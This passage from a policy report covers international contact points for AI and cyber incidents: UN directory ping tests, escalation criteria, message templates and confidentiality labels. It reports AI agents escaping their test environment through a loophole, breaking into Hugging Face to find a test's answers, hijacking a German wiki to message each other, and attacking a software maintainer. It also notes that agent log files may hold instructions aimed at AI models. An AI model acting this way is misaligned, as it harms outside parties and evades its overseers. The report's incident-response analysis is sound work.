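The calculation above changes if office addresses stay valid longer than personal ones. If only 10% of entries went wrong each year, testing every six months would leave an average of 2% to 3% wrong. That is a smaller share than if personal addresses with 30% annual turnover were tested every three months, and it takes half as many tests.

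In a shared mailbox, unlike most personal ones, a message can go unanswered because each person with access assumes that somebody else will reply. The usual remedy is a rota that makes one named person responsible each day, with a second person who receives any message the first has not opened within a set time. A reply to a ping test from a shared mailbox is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because it may come from the only person who checks the mailbox reliably, and that person may be away when an incident occurs.

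When a contact repeatedly fails to respond, the manager must either delete the entry or keep one that probably does not work. Annex A has no rule for removing unresponsive contacts and sets no expiry date for entries, so a state could miss every test and stay on the list.

Removing unresponsive contacts would save time during an incident and keep the directory from overstating its coverage. But if UNODA had deleted every contact who failed to answer the December 2024 test, at least 20 of the 112 states would have disappeared from the directory. Governments that joined voluntarily might take this as a punishment and not come back. UNODA has been careful to tell states that the tests are not meant to censure anyone.

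An intergovernmental directory would probably do better to keep the entry, mark it as unconfirmed and give the state's mission in New York as a fallback. The mission's staff may know nothing about computer security, but they can find somebody in the capital. Some states might object to a record of their failure to reply, although only governments with access to the directory would see it.

The manager of a company directory could be stricter. If an AI developer missed two tests and then didn't answer a phone call, removing its entry would seem fair, since the company could ask to rejoin once it had fixed the problem. The manager should tell other members about the removal, because some may have copied the old details into their emergency plans.

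### What a reply does not prove

In a ping test, contacts confirm receipt of an email. A reply shows that the address works and that a person, or possibly an automatic responder, is at the other end. It does not show whether the contact can order a server offline, wake a minister or share a log file, so someone too junior to get anything done could pass every test.

The UN test's 48-hour deadline is also long compared with an actual incident. The malicious package that Anthropic's model uploaded in 2026 was available for about an hour. A contact who replied the next day would have counted as responsive in the UN's test, but too late to stop anyone from downloading the package. For diplomatic contacts, 48 hours may be enough, since a misunderstanding between governments often takes days to develop. Technical contacts who help stop attacks need tests with a shorter deadline, including some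 at night or at the weekend.

UNODA sends its tests by email, so they do not check the telephone numbers, which a caller is most likely to use when the email system is under attack. A prompt reply to a neutral UN office also does not show how a government would treat a complaint from a rival. Argentina's delegate told the July 2026 session that the directory's success would depend on more than periodic ping tests, because states also need enough confidence in the directory to use it when necessary.

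Managers can learn more by making the test a little harder. They could phone the duty line outside office hours, or ask the diplomatic contact to have the technical contact reply, which would show whether the two know each other. They could also ask a question that requires some knowledge of the government, such as which office can order an internet provider to block an address.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which manages the system for warning other countries of nuclear accidents, tests contact points separately from emergency response in its ConvEx exercises. The simplest type, ConvEx-1, checks that national contact points are reachable and respond promptly. In the larger types, national authorities practise parts of their response or work through a simulated emergency. These larger exercises cost far more than sending an email, so the IAEA holds the largest ones only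 every few years. The UN has also begun to supplement its ping tests with simulation exercises.

A useful middle course for an AI developer would be a short phone call to test the powers listed in its directory entry. The caller would ask the duty officer who can suspend an account or restrict a model at that moment, and how long reaching them would take. Even if the officer has to ask a colleague and call back in 20 minutes, the answer is useful because other members then know how much time to allow.

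## Deciding when an incident warrants contact abroad

An official can use a directory to find whom to call about an incident, but not to decide whether to call. Most incidents don't warrant a call. A foreign ministry has no interest in a chatbot that promises one customer the wrong refund, and a contact who receives many reports like that will stop reading them.

An escalation threshold is the agreed set of conditions under which officials contact other countries about an incident. In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues proposed one for AI incidents, with eight criteria that an assessor works through in order.

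### Eight criteria in a fixed order

The team first looked at how people in public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety decide when to raise an alarm, and at what AI laws already require. From this they drew 27 candidate considerations. They kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent in another field and could be answered with the information available early on. Many of the others became sub-questions.

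They dropped one possible criterion, whether anybody intended the harm, because assessors can rarely tell at first. The World Health Organization's rules likewise require countries to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. Leaving intent out seems right for deciding whether to call, although the other government may well ask about it first.

Each incident receives one of three labels. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should have the information or may need help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

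| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI involvement | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | No: discard. Unclear: keep it and gather evidence |
| 2. Scope | Do the applicable rules exclude this field, for example military use? | Yes: discard |
| 3. Immediate danger | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Are the weights of a dangerous model out, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system? | Any yes: escalate |
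| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with another recent one? | Yes: assess them as a group |
| 5a. Kind of harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, such as injury, financial loss or loss of privacy? | No: go to 6 |
| 5b. Severity | Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | Yes: escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries? If not, is it spreading across borders? | Harm in two countries: escalate. Spreading: escalate if containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, otherwise alert |
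| 7. Permanent damage | Does irreversible damage in one country have consequences for others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Did somebody narrowly avert level 4 or 5 harm, from a fault that other AI systems may share? | Yes: alert. No: discard |

An incident that fails either the AI involvement question or the scope question is not considered further. The immediate-danger questions are triggered by the type of event, so nobody has to show that harm has occurred. Only the severity question sets a threshold on a scale of harm, and the near-miss question applies that threshold to harm that did not happen.

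To answer the pattern question, an assessor groups incidents that occur within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical cause, such as the same model. The limit is about 60 days for a similar deployment or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, because these links take longer to notice.

In the flowchart, severe harm is enough to escalate an incident even if no other country is exposed. Elsewhere, Gomez and colleagues say the harm must also spread across borders. The stricter version suits a directory better, since a foreign contact can do little about a disaster confined to one country.

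### The trial on ten incidents

Of the ten documented incidents on which the team tried the criteria, five escalated:

- a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used Claude
- the Grok deepfakes
- psychological harm to chatbot users
- an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence
- the planting of Russian disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data.

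Two incidents produced alerts. One was an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The three discards are harder to accept. One was an alleged ricin plot in India, where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding it seems to contradict the instruction to keep unclear cases. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, which the team rated as probably the most severe of the ten. The framework proposes no exclusions of its own, but in the trial the team followed the military exclusion in existing law. The last was a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had allegedly seen the attacker's violent conversations and not told the police, but AI had not helped cause the attack.

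Gomez and colleagues also give two explanations for escalating the deepfakes. One is that the images together reached severity level 4 or 5. The other is that no single kind of harm exceeded level 3, but the incident escalated because it had crossed borders, with regulators in 12 jurisdictions investigating. The team concludes that the severity scale barely works for manipulation and psychological harm.

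The trial is useful for finding gaps in the criteria. It is of little use for assessing false alarms, because the team that designed the criteria also picked the ten incidents, all of them prominent. A fairer test would include a few hundred ordinary incidents and assessors from outside the team.

### What present rules can miss

A thief who has a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But California's SB 53 generally requires a developer to report such a theft only after it has led to physical harm, and the EU's definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on harm that has already occurred. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that it may be too late to intervene by the time somebody confirms harm that the developer can't see, so their criteria treat the theft itself as the trigger.

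Gradual harms have no single event to report. OpenAI has found signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which is more than 500,000 people. The total is always large and international, even though any one conversation looks minor. An assessor who counted it as cross-border harm would have to escalate it permanently, and recipients would soon learn nothing from the alert.

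Banks have a similar problem because fraud never stops, so they measure the usual level of losses and raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues recommend this approach for AI, but developers would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, whereas Anthropic has measured how often conversations could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Regulators could compare such figures at regular meetings and use the directory only for sudden increases.

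A company can spot repeated failures in its own model, but only somebody with reports from several companies can notice that different models have started behaving in the same harmful way. Even those reports would not always be enough. Three of the four incidents in the Russian influence campaign left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents, but this took months or years, by which time the 90-day limit would have expired.

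### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both of which it was testing with reduced safeguards. The breach happened after the April paper, so it is a good new case on which to try the flowchart.

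Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Test agents reach the internet through a loophole. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some unauthorised access |
| 27 June | A security tool flags the agents' activity. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that somebody has taken administrator control of an internal server, and shuts the server down |
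| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and the companies establish the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

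Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until it saw this announcement. The two companies' public statements came five days apart, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

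The companies were in touch for three of those days without realising they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. If the two had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have found the link sooner, though Hugging Face may not have noticed the name by then.

### Applying the criteria to the breach

On 16 July, an assessor could already have confidently answered yes to the question about AI involvement without knowing whose AI it was. No exclusion applied, and there was no sign of help with a weapon or of stolen model weights.

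The question about the developer's control is harder. Nobody could confirm that the developer was able to stop the agents, because nobody knew who the developer was. A literal reading of the question would justify escalating. But in their own trial, Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to the case of the agent that attacked the software maintainer, although its operator was also unknown. Escalation on these grounds would have been hard to justify after OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 20 July.

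The agents had copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The harm was probably level 3, which requires a response but falls short of "severe". Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the known damage was mostly in the same country as the developer. The near-miss question gives a clearer result, because tampering with those public files could have affected users all over the world and other developers run similar tests. The breach therefore warranted at least an alert.

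The result changes if the assessor groups the Hugging Face break-in with another incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's took over DseWiki, a German website for software developers, and used it to leave one another messages. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face also used improvised message boards. If the assessor accepts that as a common cause, the group includes harm in both Germany and the United States, so the assessor escalates it.

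Nobody outside OpenAI could have made that connection in July, because the wiki incident did not become public until September. Anthropic's first break-in, in April, might have belonged in the group too, but Anthropic had not yet discovered it.

### How officials treated it

California's emergency office decided that the hack was not reportable under SB 53. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" in the law. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argued that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI, which had opposed the earlier bill, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

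Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* quotes a European Commission spokesman confirming on 23 July that OpenAI had reported its cyber incident to the Commission. The Commission's new enforcement powers over such companies did not begin until 2 August. The notice came directly from the company and didn't depend on a call between governments.

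The EU's threshold isn't entirely clear either. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did submit a report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not reveal when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was prompt (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). OpenAI submitted no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be to be reportable. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches in such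 cases.

### False alarms and late warnings

A low threshold produces trivial alerts, and a high one delays or prevents important warnings. Trivial alerts can quickly outnumber important ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a national authority hears of 1,000 AI incidents a year, of which ten warrant contact abroad. A strict rule catches six of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A moderate rule catches nine and wrongly flags 5%, and a loose rule catches all ten and wrongly flags 20%.

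| Rule | Serious incidents caught | Needless alerts | Share of alerts that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 10 | 10 | 38% |
| Moderate | 9 of 10 | 50 | 15% |
| Loose | 10 of 10 | 198 | 5% |

The loose rule catches one more serious incident than the moderate rule but produces 148 more needless alerts. That could still be worthwhile if the extra incident is a stolen model that can help build a weapon. An alert is generally worth sending when the probability that the incident is serious exceeds the harm from a needless alert divided by the harm that an early warning would prevent. If the first harm is a thousandth of the second, a probability of 0.1% is enough.

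Each alert becomes more of a burden as the number of alerts grows. If 100 countries used the loose rule and sent every alert to every contact, each contact would receive more than 50 a day. Even under the strict rule, each would receive about four. Officials can avoid many of these messages by writing only to the countries an incident is likely to affect. The separate "alert" category also helps, because a short notice that needs no reply takes less work to handle than a request for urgent action.

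Gomez and colleagues note that an alarm based on weak evidence of AI involvement may cause needless disruption and reduce trust in the process, while waiting for better evidence may let the harm spread. Where harm could be permanent, they recommend starting from the worst plausible case and lowering the rating as facts come in, because a warning sent too late may be useless. Most incidents are uncertain in their first hours, so following this advice would produce many alerts. The approach would work better if senders also had to withdraw alerts that turned out to be wrong.

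### Fixed triggers or judgment

The events of 27 June are a good argument for fixed triggers. OpenAI's staff knew that test agents were using an internal server in unintended ways but judged that the test could continue. OpenAI now says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A rule requiring staff to stop the test and warn other developers might have prevented the breach. It might also have led Anthropic to check its own records before late July.

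Fixed triggers also limit how much a developer's self-interest can affect the decision to report an incident. Between governments, an automatic notice is easier to send and less insulting to receive, because the sender is following a rule and has not singled anyone out. The World Health Organization's rules require such a notice for even a single case of smallpox or a few other diseases. American and Chinese officials have discussed a channel for AI incidents but have not yet agreed on triggers for it.

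The case for judgment is that rules are written with past incidents in mind. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both figures. A precise threshold also gives a company a reason to estimate the damage at just under it. Some proposed triggers need judgment anyway, since somebody has to decide whether a model's advice about a weapon was "expert-level".

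The EU's rules for financial firms take a middle course, using several measurable signs of a major incident, including effects on more than 10% of users, disruption lasting over 24 hours and effects in at least two member states. A similar approach could work for AI, where a short list of events would always require contact and officials could add others. Officials should not be allowed to ignore a listed event, because the OpenAI case suggests that people under pressure to continue will find reasons to do so.

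The listed events need to be observable by a developer. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models. One possible trigger is unauthorised internet access by an agent under test. This would have applied to OpenAI in May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also cover many harmless lapses, so most reports should probably go to other developers and the national AI authority, and only a few to contacts abroad.

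## What happens when a contact is used

Suppose a hospital group in Country A discovers an intruder in its appointment system one night. The intruder is working from a rented server in Country B, and the files it leaves behind suggest that it is an AI agent made by a developer there. The group alerts its national CSIRT, whose duty officer decides the incident warrants contact abroad and opens the UN directory.

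### Finding the entry and choosing a channel

The officer has to choose a country before choosing a contact. A network address shows roughly where a server is, but the agent's developer and the customer who gave it a task could be in two other countries. The server's country is usually the best place to start, because a hosting company can disconnect a machine without knowing who rented it.

Country B's technical contact is the obvious recipient, but a UN directory entry doesn't show which organisations an office serves. A team that protects only government networks may have no dealings with a commercial hosting company. Many CSIRTs list the organisations they serve in a profile that follows a standard format called RFC 2350, such as GovTech's *GITSIR RFC 2350 Profile* (2023) for a Singapore government response team.

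If Country B has no entry, the officer can try a regional directory, a FIRST member or Country A's embassy. A contact who receives a message meant for another office should reply at once with that office's details. Otherwise the sender may spend hours waiting for the wrong people.

An urgent case calls for both an email with the details and a phone call to make sure somebody reads it. Some teams offer other channels. UniMS-CERT, the response team at the University of Münster, is also on chat servers that incident response teams share. OSCE states have a computer network linking their capitals, which they approved for cyber matters in 2017. Pleil (2025) found in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* that only some of them use it regularly. Dominioni records that proposals to add a real-time information-sharing platform to the UN directory raised concerns among states.

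An intruder may also be able to read the victim's messages. An agent with access to the hospital's email could find a warning about itself, so staff should discuss the break-in by phone or on devices outside the affected network.

### Proving who is writing

Country B's duty officer now has an alarming email from a stranger. The simplest way to verify it is to call Country A's number in the directory. The officer can't verify the sender by calling a number given in the email. An incoming call isn't proof either, because callers can fake their number and use AI tools to imitate a colleague's voice.

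A digital signature lets the recipient check a message without calling the sender. The sender's software signs the message with a private key. The recipient's software uses the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Many response teams sign and encrypt messages with a system called PGP. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security provides its public PGP key on request, according to GCcollab's *GC Cyber Security Event Management Tools and Templates*.

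Anyone can create a key in somebody else's name, so a signature is useful only if the recipient got the public key from a reliable source. The UN's standard entry has no field for a public key. Contacts should therefore exchange keys before an emergency, or read out the key's fingerprint (a short code derived from the key) during the call-back.

If nobody answers the listed number, the officer can try Country A's diplomatic contact or its embassy. In the meantime, the officer can take steps that would do no harm if the message were fake, such as finding out which company owns the server.

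### What to put in the message

A good message separates what the sender has observed from what the sender suspects. Country B can check whether somebody logged in from a particular address at 01:42, but not an accusation that it is attacking hospitals. Even a helpful technician would probably have to consult a ministry before answering such an accusation. If the sender later finds a mistake, a prompt correction under the same reference number limits the damage.

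The OEWG ended without agreeing on a standard form for these messages. In 2024 it had asked the UN Secretariat to develop a template for voluntary use. Dominioni dates the resulting example to March 2025, but Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* says it first circulated in April. Delegates did not discuss it in plenary until July, at the group's last session. Qatar and South Korea wanted it to stay flexible and voluntary. The EU was unenthusiastic, and the Netherlands wanted to remove it from the final report.

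That report, issued as the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), leaves the template for further discussion at the Global Mechanism. It records the view that a template should not hinder use of the directory in urgent situations, and that technical requests should be factual and objective.

The final report gives the example's title but not its fields. Delegates' suggestions give some idea of what a standard form might include. Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Slovakia made suggestions at an earlier session, according to Digital Watch, and Thailand made its own in July 2025. The table combines these suggestions with fields from a European Commission form that financial firms use to report major ICT incidents.

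| Field | Suggested by or taken from | Use in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Contact information | Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Slovakia | Lets the recipient compare the sender with the directory |
| Roles and responsibilities | Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Slovakia | Shows whether a diplomat or a technician is asking |
| Preferred channels | Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Slovakia | Avoids a reply to a mailbox that nobody reads at night |
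| Urgency | Thailand | Helps a duty officer decide whom to wake |
| Confidentiality | Thailand | Shows who else may see the message |
| Second contact person | EU form | Gives the recipient somebody to call after a shift change |
| Reference code | EU form | Keeps later messages together |
| Time of detection | EU form | Tells technicians which logs to search |
| Description | EU form | Sets out the facts |

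A form for requests between governments would also need a field for the request and the time by which the sender hopes for an answer.

A tired officer is probably more likely to forget a time zone without a form than to lose much time filling one in, though it is reasonable to worry about delays in urgent cases. The sender could leave unknown fields blank and send an update later. OSCE states already have templates for exchanging information and practise using them.

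### The Traffic Light Protocol

The sender also needs to tell the recipient how widely they may share the information. Incident response teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The current version, TLP 2.0, has four labels, one of which also has a stricter form.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
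| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A weakness the hospital has not yet fixed |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The hospital's name |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients if they need to know | Signs of the intruder that other hospitals should look for |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of the agent's methods |
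| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public warning after the incident |

Senders put the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label in an email's subject line and again above the information it covers. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. Restena (2024), a profile of a response team in Luxembourg, is labeled TLP:CLEAR because the team wants everyone to be able to read its contact details.

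The labels are a convention without legal force, so they don't protect information from a court order or a government that ignores them. It can also be unclear how they apply between countries. For a national CSIRT, "clients" can include the organisations it serves, but a foreign ministry has no obvious equivalent. Malaysia raised the protocol at the OEWG in 2023 as a possible shared standard, but it isn't among the eight confidence-building measures that states later adopted.

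In an AI incident, the sender usually wants the recipient to pass some details to a developer. To meet the UN's consent rule, the sender should name the developer in the message and specify which details it may receive. Recipients should also be careful with AI tools, because an official who pastes a TLP:RED message into an outside company's chatbot for translation has arguably disclosed it to that company.

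### From acknowledgement to closure

Country B's officer should acknowledge the message before starting to investigate, so that Country A knows somebody is working on the problem. A two-line reply with a name, a reference number and the time of the next update is enough.

If no acknowledgement arrives in the time requested, the sender should call the duty line, then Country B's other contact, then its embassy. The sender should decide on these steps and their timing before sending the email, because people busy with an incident tend to keep giving a silent contact another half-hour.

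The recipient then has to find somebody who can act. A CSIRT can ask a hosting company to disconnect a server, but in many countries it can neither order the disconnection nor obtain the customer's name. Those steps may require a regulator, the police or a court. A request to preserve logs should go out immediately, because many systems delete them automatically after a few days or weeks. If the company refuses to help, the recipient should promptly tell Country A, which can then improve its own defences or try another route.

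Several offices in Country B might start work on the same request. The CSIRT could ask the developer to stop the agent while the police ask the developer to keep it running so they can watch it. Country B should choose one office to settle such conflicts and reply to Country A.

A case can also end without anyone formally closing it. The agent stops, both teams turn to other work, and Country A never finds out whether somebody switched the agent off or it is now in another hospital. Country B should send a closing message with what it found and did, what is still unknown, and whether the confidentiality label has changed.

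### The record of real use

There appears to be no public account of a government using the UN directory in a real incident, though some cases may be confidential. In October 2025, when more than 120 countries had joined, UNIDIR held an event to collect their experiences with the directory, as it announced in *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

The OSCE's older network has a slightly better record. In addition to Kazakhstan's request for information from another state, Pleil lists two public examples:

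- During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Czech Republic warned other OSCE states of malicious cyber activity against hospitals.
- Since May 2022, Germany has shared information on major incidents, including a 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, which provides computer services to local governments.

The Czech and German messages were warnings, which can be useful even if nobody replies. Only Kazakhstan asked another state for something. These cases show that states use the network, but they are poor evidence that contact stops attacks, because the countries chose to publicise them and the OSCE's secretariat does not track use.

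Contacts could keep a simple log of when they sent a message, when they got an acknowledgement and when somebody acted on the message. UNODA could then publish totals without naming countries.

### Practising with the directory

The UN held its first simulation exercise for the directory on 10, 11, 17 and 18 March 2025. The OEWG's chair convened it with interested states and with support from UNODA, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union. Participants practised using the directory and learned how the diplomatic and technical roles differ. The plan was to run the exercise virtually and then hold a discussion in person.

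The OEWG's final report does not describe the scenario or say how many states took part. *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) reports that simulations helped delegates understand how to use the directory in an incident. UNIDIR published that assessment and also helped run the exercise, so the assessment is partly an organiser's view of its own event. Figures such as the time contacts took to reach the right office would be more persuasive. The OEWG asked UNODA in its final report to hold regular exercises, where UNODA could collect such figures.

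Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals* describes an early plan to build up exercises gradually, possibly starting with diplomatic contacts. Including both diplomatic and technical contacts from the start seems better, because the handover between a technician and a diplomat in the same country is one of the more likely places for a message to get stuck.

The OSCE has tested its contacts twice a year since 2016. The easier tests give them 24 hours to confirm their details, and the harder ones give them 48 hours to deal with an invented cross-border incident. Pleil reports a good response rate overall but gives no figures. In 2024 and 2025, officials also talked through invented crises in tabletop exercises on the OSCE's procedure for states that suspect one another. The 2025 exercise used the contacts, the secure network and the message templates together.

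### When the other government is a suspect

Country A may suspect that Country B's government sent the agent. In that case, a detailed technical message could reveal to the attackers which of their methods the hospital has noticed, and Country B would probably deny an accusation made without details.

In this kind of situation, a state can use the OSCE's consultation procedure to ask for clarification, request that the activity stop or seek help, all without making a public accusation. No state has yet used it in a real case. PIR Center asked in 2023 what would happen if the receiving state disputed the facts, or ignored the message on the grounds that cyber norms are voluntary. Country A has to plan for not getting an answer.

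A cautious message would come from Country A's diplomatic contact. The contact would give the server's address and the times of the connections, but not how the hospital detected them. The contact would also ask Country B to stop the traffic by a specific time. Meanwhile, Country A should continue to block the intruder and warn its allies, since its safety can't depend on a suspect's help.

The suspicion may also be mistaken. Pleil describes "false flag" operations, in which attackers imitate someone else by planting foreign-language text or reusing another group's code. A government framed in this way has good reason to cooperate.

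Rival states sometimes talk about cyber incidents. In July 2021, American officials said they regularly contacted Russia about them, including ransomware attacks from Russian territory. The Institute for Security and Technology says the two countries used channels originally meant for nuclear crises. In 2022, Russia proposed that UN contacts keep in touch whatever the international situation and be exempt from sanctions. Trust is still limited. At the OEWG's February 2025 session, Germany and France raised concerns about misuse of the directory, according to Digital Watch. A state could, for example, send a false request for help to learn what another country knows about an attacker.

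### When the message is forged

A forger could use a fake warning to make Country B switch off a legitimate server, or to start a quarrel between two governments. The attachment might also contain malicious software. Forgers often claim that there is no time for checks, which is also true in some real emergencies.

Country B's officer can deal with this by requiring more proof for riskier actions. Searching Country B's own records needs hardly any proof. Asking a company to disconnect a server should require a successful call-back or a valid signature from a key the officer already trusts. An action that could endanger people, such as shutting down a machine that a power company uses, should require confirmation from a second person in Country A, because an intruder might control the first person's account.

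If the call-back shows the message is fake, the officer should keep a copy and tell UNODA, which can warn other contacts. Country A also needs to know that somebody is impersonating it.

Log files from an AI agent carry another risk, because they may contain instructions written for an AI model. If the recipient asks an AI assistant to summarise the files, the assistant might follow those instructions. It is safer to open the files on an isolated machine and keep them away from any assistant that can send email or change settings.

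### When the incident is faster than the offices

The hospital's first defence is to disable stolen accounts and disconnect affected systems, which it can do without help from abroad. Stopping the agent at its source and finding other victims requires Country B's help. Every office between the hospital and the developer adds delay.

A message is likely to get a faster response if it passes through fewer organizations. Suppose Country A's message has to go through Country B's CSIRT and its AI authority before it reaches the developer's duty team. If each of the three has a hypothetical 80% chance of acting within an hour of receiving the message, and delays at one don't affect the others, the chance that all three do so is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and the process could still take up to three hours. If Country A called the duty team directly, there would be an 80% chance that the team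 acted within one hour.

A developer can't look up Country A's CSIRT in the UN directory to verify a call, so Country A should call the developer and Country B's CSIRT at the same time. The developer can start checking its logs while Country B's CSIRT confirms that the caller is genuine.

Governments and companies can save more time by authorising duty officers in advance to take steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending an account for a few hours. They can also send a short first alert and add details later. Training for such fast incidents has begun. On 6 May 2026, the UN's computing centre (UNICC, 2026) ran an exercise for staff from the UN system and other international organisations on how AI speeds up both cyberthreats and decisions. The exercise covered crisis leadership rather than the directory, but officials who use the directory will face the same time pressure.

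### A sample message

The message below is from Country A's CSIRT to Country B's. Its network addresses belong to a range reserved for examples. It contains no telephone number, so the recipient has to look one up in the directory.

| Field | Message |
|---|---|
| Subject | TLP:AMBER+STRICT. URGENT. Suspected AI agent in a hospital system. Reference A-0309-01 |
| From | Duty officer, national CSIRT of Country A (technical contact) |
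| To | Technical contact of Country B |
| Copy | Diplomatic contact of Country A, for information |
| Sent | 9 March 2027, 03:10 UTC |
| How to check this message | Call the number listed for us in the UN directory and quote the reference. |
| What we have observed | At 01:42 UTC somebody used a stolen password to enter a hospital group's appointment system from 203.0.113.24. At 02:20 the intruder created two administrator accounts. The address appears to belong to a hosting company in your country. |
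| Why we suspect an AI agent | The intruder left files that list its next steps and name an AI developer in your country. Somebody may have planted them. We do not know who is operating the agent, and we are not alleging that any government is involved. |
| Effects | Staff cannot change appointments. We have found no changes to medical records, but we are still checking. |
| What we have done | The hospital disabled all three accounts and blocked the address at 02:50. The intruder tried to return at 03:02 from 203.0.113.57, which appears to belong to the same company. |
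| What we ask of you | Please ask the hosting company to disconnect both servers and preserve their contents. Please ask the developer whether the agent is running on its systems, to stop it if so, and to keep all logs from 8 March onwards. |
| Who may see this | You may give the addresses, times and copies of the intruder's files to the hosting company and the developer. Please do not tell them that the victim is a hospital. |
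| When we need a reply | Please acknowledge by 03:40 UTC and tell us by 05:10 what you have been able to do. Please telephone first and send details by encrypted email. |
| If we do not hear from you | We will call your duty line at 03:40 and your diplomatic contact at 04:10. We are also trying to reach both companies directly. |
| Next update | 06:00 UTC, or earlier if we need to correct anything in this message. |

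## How voluntary participation affects uptake

No government has to name a contact for the Global POC Directory, and about a third have not. When the directory opened in May 2024, 92 of the UN's 193 member states had named one, and by the second ping test that December, 112 had. Digital Watch reports 116 for February 2025, and UNIDIR put the number above 120 that October. In July 2026, Russia's delegate told the Global Mechanism that 125 states had joined, according to the UN transcript. Russia calls the directory its own initiative and has an interest in reporting progress, but its figure is consistent with the earlier ones.

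| Date | States with a contact | Share of UN members | Pairs of states with both sides listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 92 | 48% | 23% |
| December 2024 | 112 | 58% | 34% |
| February 2025 | 116 | 60% | 36% |
| October 2025 | At least 121 | 63% | 39% |
| July 2026 | 125 | 65% | 42% |

The directory gained 24 members in its first nine months and only nine in the next 17 months. At the slower pace, the remaining 68 states would take more than ten years to join.

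### Members and connections

The values in the last column of the table are lower than those in the column before it because two states can connect only if both are listed. The sender looks up the recipient, and the recipient needs the sender's entry to call back. A directory with *n* members connects *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. At the launch, 92 members made 4,186 pairs, or 23% of the 18,528 possible across the whole UN. Squaring the 48% share of UN states that were members gives almost the same answer.

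Late joiners add more connections than early ones did. The 93rd state to join added 92 connections, and the 126th will add 125. Connecting half of all pairs of states takes 137 members, and connecting 90% takes 184.

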